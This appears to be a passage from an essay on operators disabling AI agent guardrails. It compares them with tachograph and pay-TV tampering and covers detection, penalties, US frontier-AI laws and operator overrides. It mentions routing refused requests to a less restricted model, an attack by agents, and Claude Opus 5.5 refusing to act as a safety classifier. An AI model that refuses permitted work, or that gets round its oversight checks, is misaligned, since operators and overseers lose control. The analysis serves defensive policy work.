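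Older tamper-resistant devices show this effect. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, by Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 study of reference monitors), examines plans for new devices to record lorry drivers' speed and working hours. For comparison, the report describes pay-television cards, which all contained the same secrets, so a pirate who extracted them from one card could forge cards for thousands of viewers. The laboratory equipment cost about 150,000 ECU (the euro's predecessor), or 15 ECU per buyer when spread over 10,000 buyers. The broadcaster BSkyB had to replace all its cards about once a year and put its losses from forgery at £30 million.

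Attacks on mobile phone cards had not become widespread. Anderson attributes this to each card holding its own secret, so breaking one brings little benefit. Motive may also explain part of the difference between phone cards and pay-television cards. In a talk, Anderson pointed out that phone users have no real reason to break into their own cards, whereas pay-television viewers could get free programmes by breaking into theirs.

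Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* (2020) draws a similar lesson from prepaid electricity meters. Few customers will work out how to cheat on their own, but many more will cheat if somebody offers them a simple, low-risk method, so designers should concentrate on preventing fraud that one person can sell to many. Giving each meter its own key helps, but doesn't protect against a fault that all the meters share. Such a fault in one make of meter let customers get free credit, and the company had to withdraw 100,000 meters after people began to exploit it.

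Tachograph tampering has become an industry of this kind. Online shops sell manipulated tachographs and installation, so the buyer needs no technical skill. According to Trans.INFO's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*, tampering usually costs about €3,000, and a Dutch inspector says the transport company earns much more than that from it.

Software guardrails are especially vulnerable because every installation of a product usually runs the same code. Instructions for removing the guardrail from one copy will likely work on others, and they can be copied for free. Giving each machine its own key would make a stolen key less useful, but only if customers check which machine signed a proof. If they accept a signature from any genuine chip, one stolen key could serve many dishonest operators. The supplier can also release an update that defeats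 a published method, but operators who want to keep using the method won't install the update voluntarily.

### Cheaper and more accurate checks

People gain less from removing a guardrail if it interrupts them less often. Suppose an agent proposes 200 harmless actions a day and each wrong block takes two minutes of the user's time. With only its first stage, auto mode would wrongly block 8.5% of those actions, and the user would lose 34 minutes a day. With both stages, the rate falls to 0.4% and the loss to under 2 minutes. At the wage used above, the second stage lowers the yearly gain from removing the guardrail from about $7,500 to $350.

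Price can also give operators a reason to turn a guardrail off. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the computation that auto mode's classifier uses, so they no longer save money by turning it off. It planned to stop charging business and cloud customers too. The effect is probably modest, because the classifier used few extra tokens per tool call and the delay was likely a bigger drawback than the charge. Anthropic's probe for weapons questions suggests that some checks can become cheap enough for a supplier to pay for. But a supplier that pays for the checks also has a reason to make them cheaper, and customers may not notice if this weakens the checks.

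Suppliers can instead charge operators for security fixes. IRU (2026), an association for road transport companies, objected to one such charge in June. After security flaws were found in the newest approved tachographs, one manufacturer paid for the mandatory updates, while the other made operators buy vouchers for them. IRU thinks manufacturers should bear the cost, which is unsurprising because it represents the companies that would otherwise pay. Still, a guardrail supplier that charged for repairs would give operators a reason to delay them.

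There is only weak evidence that making a guardrail less intrusive keeps people from bypassing it. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and quotes an engineer at Gusto who prefers auto mode to bypassing the checks. But these are a vendor's customer stories, and the usage figures predate the change of default, so they can't show whether fewer people now bypass the checks. Anthropic also found that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, but those users may already have been more active.

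### Harder removal

Central settings can make it harder for a company's own staff to remove guardrails. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. But administrators can also use these settings to turn auto mode off for everyone.

Newer technology isn't always harder to tamper with. When tachographs changed from mechanical to electronic connections, convictions for tampering with the connections rose tenfold, according to Anderson. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn also warned against relying on smartcards, because attackers routinely broke them.

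Designers can also give people unnecessary reasons to tamper. European lorries have a speed limiter that depends on the tachograph, which records working hours, so a driver who only wants to go faster also has a reason to falsify that record. Anderson calls this a design error. One manufacturer put the anti-lock brakes on the same circuit as the tachograph to discourage drivers from cutting its power, but many cut it anyway and drove without anti-lock braking.

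A single bypass mode creates a similar problem for coding agents. Someone who is tired of approving test runs may turn it on and also lose the check on deleting shared branches. Separate controls would let that person turn off the prompts for test runs and keep the check on deletions.

Even a guardrail that nobody can alter may not cover all of an operator's work. In a British survey of 1,060 tachograph convictions, about 70% involved no tampering with the device. Some companies arranged their paperwork so that two drivers appeared to be four. An operator could similarly leave a guardrail intact and give the risky jobs to an unguarded agent. But the survey may understate technical tampering because it counts only convictions. Only six of the convictions involved radio-controlled devices, which the police found very hard to detect and believed were spreading.

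### Better detection

Tachograph inspections show how hard it is to estimate the chance of detection. Trans.INFO reports that Dutch inspectors find manipulation in 5% to 30% of checks. The share rises when they discover a new method of manipulation and falls when offenders switch to another. ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021) reports that police found 796 manipulations among about 329,000 lorries and buses (0.24%) in a week of checks across Europe. In 2002, before digital tachographs, checks on a million vehicles found about 70,000 frauds or attempted frauds (7%), according to the Chamber of Commerce of Maremma and Tirreno's *The tachograph*.

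These percentages are the share of inspected vehicles in which inspectors found manipulation, not the model's p, which is the chance of catching someone who has tampered. Much of the variation may come from which vehicles the inspectors chose and how closely they looked.

Comparing records from separate sources can reveal tampering that an inspection of the device would miss. In a French case described by Trans.INFO, a lorry had travelled 634 kilometres but its tachograph had recorded only 301. British authorities compare a sample of recorded journeys with data from number-plate cameras and look more closely at a company if the two disagree.

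In the repository example, the customer could compare the guardrail's log with the shared server's own record of pushes and deletions. If the server recorded 40 changes and the guardrail checked only 25, the operator would have to explain the other 15. This works only for actions that leave a record outside the operator's control. If the agent deleted a file on the operator's own machine, there might be no such record.

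The records also need enough detail to reveal suspicious patterns. Paper tachograph charts showed a driver's speed throughout the day, and experienced inspectors could often tell when a trace looked wrong. The digital replacement mostly showed whether the driver had broken a rule, which made such patterns harder to spot. A guardrail log that contains only "no violations" would have the same weakness.

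### Penalties, contracts and insurance

In the model, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. But a penalty has no effect if the offender can avoid paying it. Foreign lorry drivers in Britain often failed to appear in court, so in March 2018 the government let officials issue immediate fines for past offences visible in the vehicle's or driver's records. Anderson reports that the number of fines rose almost tenfold. This shows that more offenders were penalised, but not that fewer drivers broke the rules.

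Some penalties interrupt the offender's business. Authorities may immobilise a lorry until someone removes the unauthorised device, and a company that tampers seriously or repeatedly can lose its right to operate. A shared server that rejects work without a valid proof also interrupts business, and the customer doesn't have to wait for a court or show that the agent caused damage.

A contract could also set a fixed payment for every job that arrives without a valid proof, so the customer would not have to estimate a loss that may never have occurred. In *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law firm Shumaker expects the state's new AI law to reshape contracts with AI suppliers, but this forecast is not evidence that such terms deter tampering.

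Car insurance is a partial precedent. Some insurers require young or high-risk drivers to fit a device that tracks their journeys, and charge far more per mile for evening driving in a city than for an afternoon on a country road. An insurer could charge less for a guarded agent, or refuse a claim if the guardrail was off. But lower prices create a motive to falsify the record, as Anderson notes about the tracking devices, so the insurer would need a record that the operator can't alter.

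Penalties for disabling a guardrail are fair only if the evidence is reliable. Anderson served as an expert witness in several British cases about electronic ankle tags, which report whether offenders break a curfew. In one case, the logs contained many false alarms, and the contractor dropped the prosecution after the defence asked to examine the equipment. In another, the government accused a man of tampering with his tag after it broke, but tests showed that ordinary wear could break the plastic. An operator accused of disabling a guardrail would similarly need access to the logs, the software and its false-alarm rate.

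### Whom the three state laws bind

California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models generally don't apply to ordinary companies that deploy agents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use almost the same definitions. A "frontier developer" is someone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, and most of the duties apply only to large developers.

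A firm that rents a model and configures an agent hasn't trained a frontier model, so these definitions don't cover it. A small amount of extra training probably wouldn't change that, because the California and New York definitions depend on how much computing power the person has used or intends to use. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

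| Law | In effect from | Maximum civil penalty | Annual independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes, from 2028 |

The California maximum comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators had reduced it from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The New York date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois date and identifies the audits as the main difference from the other two laws. The Illinois penalties come from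 a version of the bill that predates its enactment.

The laws do matter when a large developer runs agents internally, because it is then the operator too. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. A developer that switched off a guardrail it had promised in its framework could face a penalty. But a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so damage to its reputation may be the stronger deterrent.

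These laws leave a gap when a customer removes the guardrail. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models. New York's law lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but doesn't require that other party to keep a guardrail running. Neither New York's law nor the Illinois bill gives injured people a new right to sue. Both preserve duties under other laws, so if an unguarded agent destroyed a customer's data, the customer might still have a claim for negligence or breach of contract.

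### The case for operator control

Operators sometimes have good reasons to override a guardrail. Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that limits designed for the general public can obstruct people who defend computer systems. Defenders may need to analyse malicious software or understand how an attack works, and a model may refuse because the request resembles an attacker's. Talos calls the time lost to these refusals a "safety penalty".

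Talos's main example is Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. The company's usual hosted model refused to help investigate, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, which delayed the work. Talos points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly. It thinks safeguards should remain, but each organisation should control its own.

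The example shows that false refusals can do harm in an emergency, but not how often this happens. Talos gives no refusal rates and advises security teams to measure their own. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since Cisco sells security products to the organisations Talos is advising. Companies that sell access to hosted models have the opposite interest, because customers who run their own models may buy less from them.

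The argument applies less directly to runtime guardrails, because Hugging Face's problem was a model that refused to answer, not a check that blocked an agent's action. Talos accepts that restrictions may be welcome for keeping agents in check. It also suggests automatically sending refused requests to a less restricted model. This may suit the analysis of malicious code, but if a guardrail sent every blocked deletion to a more lenient judge, that judge would in effect set the limit.

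Operators also need to be able to repair a guardrail. For example, when Claude Opus 5.5 refused to act as Claude Code's second-stage classifier, an operator who couldn't change the classifier would have had to wait for the supplier to fix it or stop using the agent.

Operators also use their control to tighten guardrails. Vorwerck describes engineers at Nuro who prohibit the most dangerous commands and an engineer at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Gusto engineer who prefers auto mode for most work still checks each action by hand when changing live systems. A supplier couldn't easily choose the right setting for all these operators.

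But anyone who can repair a guardrail can also tamper with it. Mechanics who calibrate digital tachographs have special cards, and someone who misuses one can make past records unreadable. Britain requires mechanics to pass a criminal records check before they get a card, but Anderson notes that dishonest owners of repair firms can set up new firms.

A safer override would turn off the guardrail for one action or a short period and leave a record that the operator can't erase. A programmer using a personal laptop might not need the record if only their own files are at risk. An outside firm should have to send the record to its customer, who could then decide whether to accept work done while the guardrail was off.
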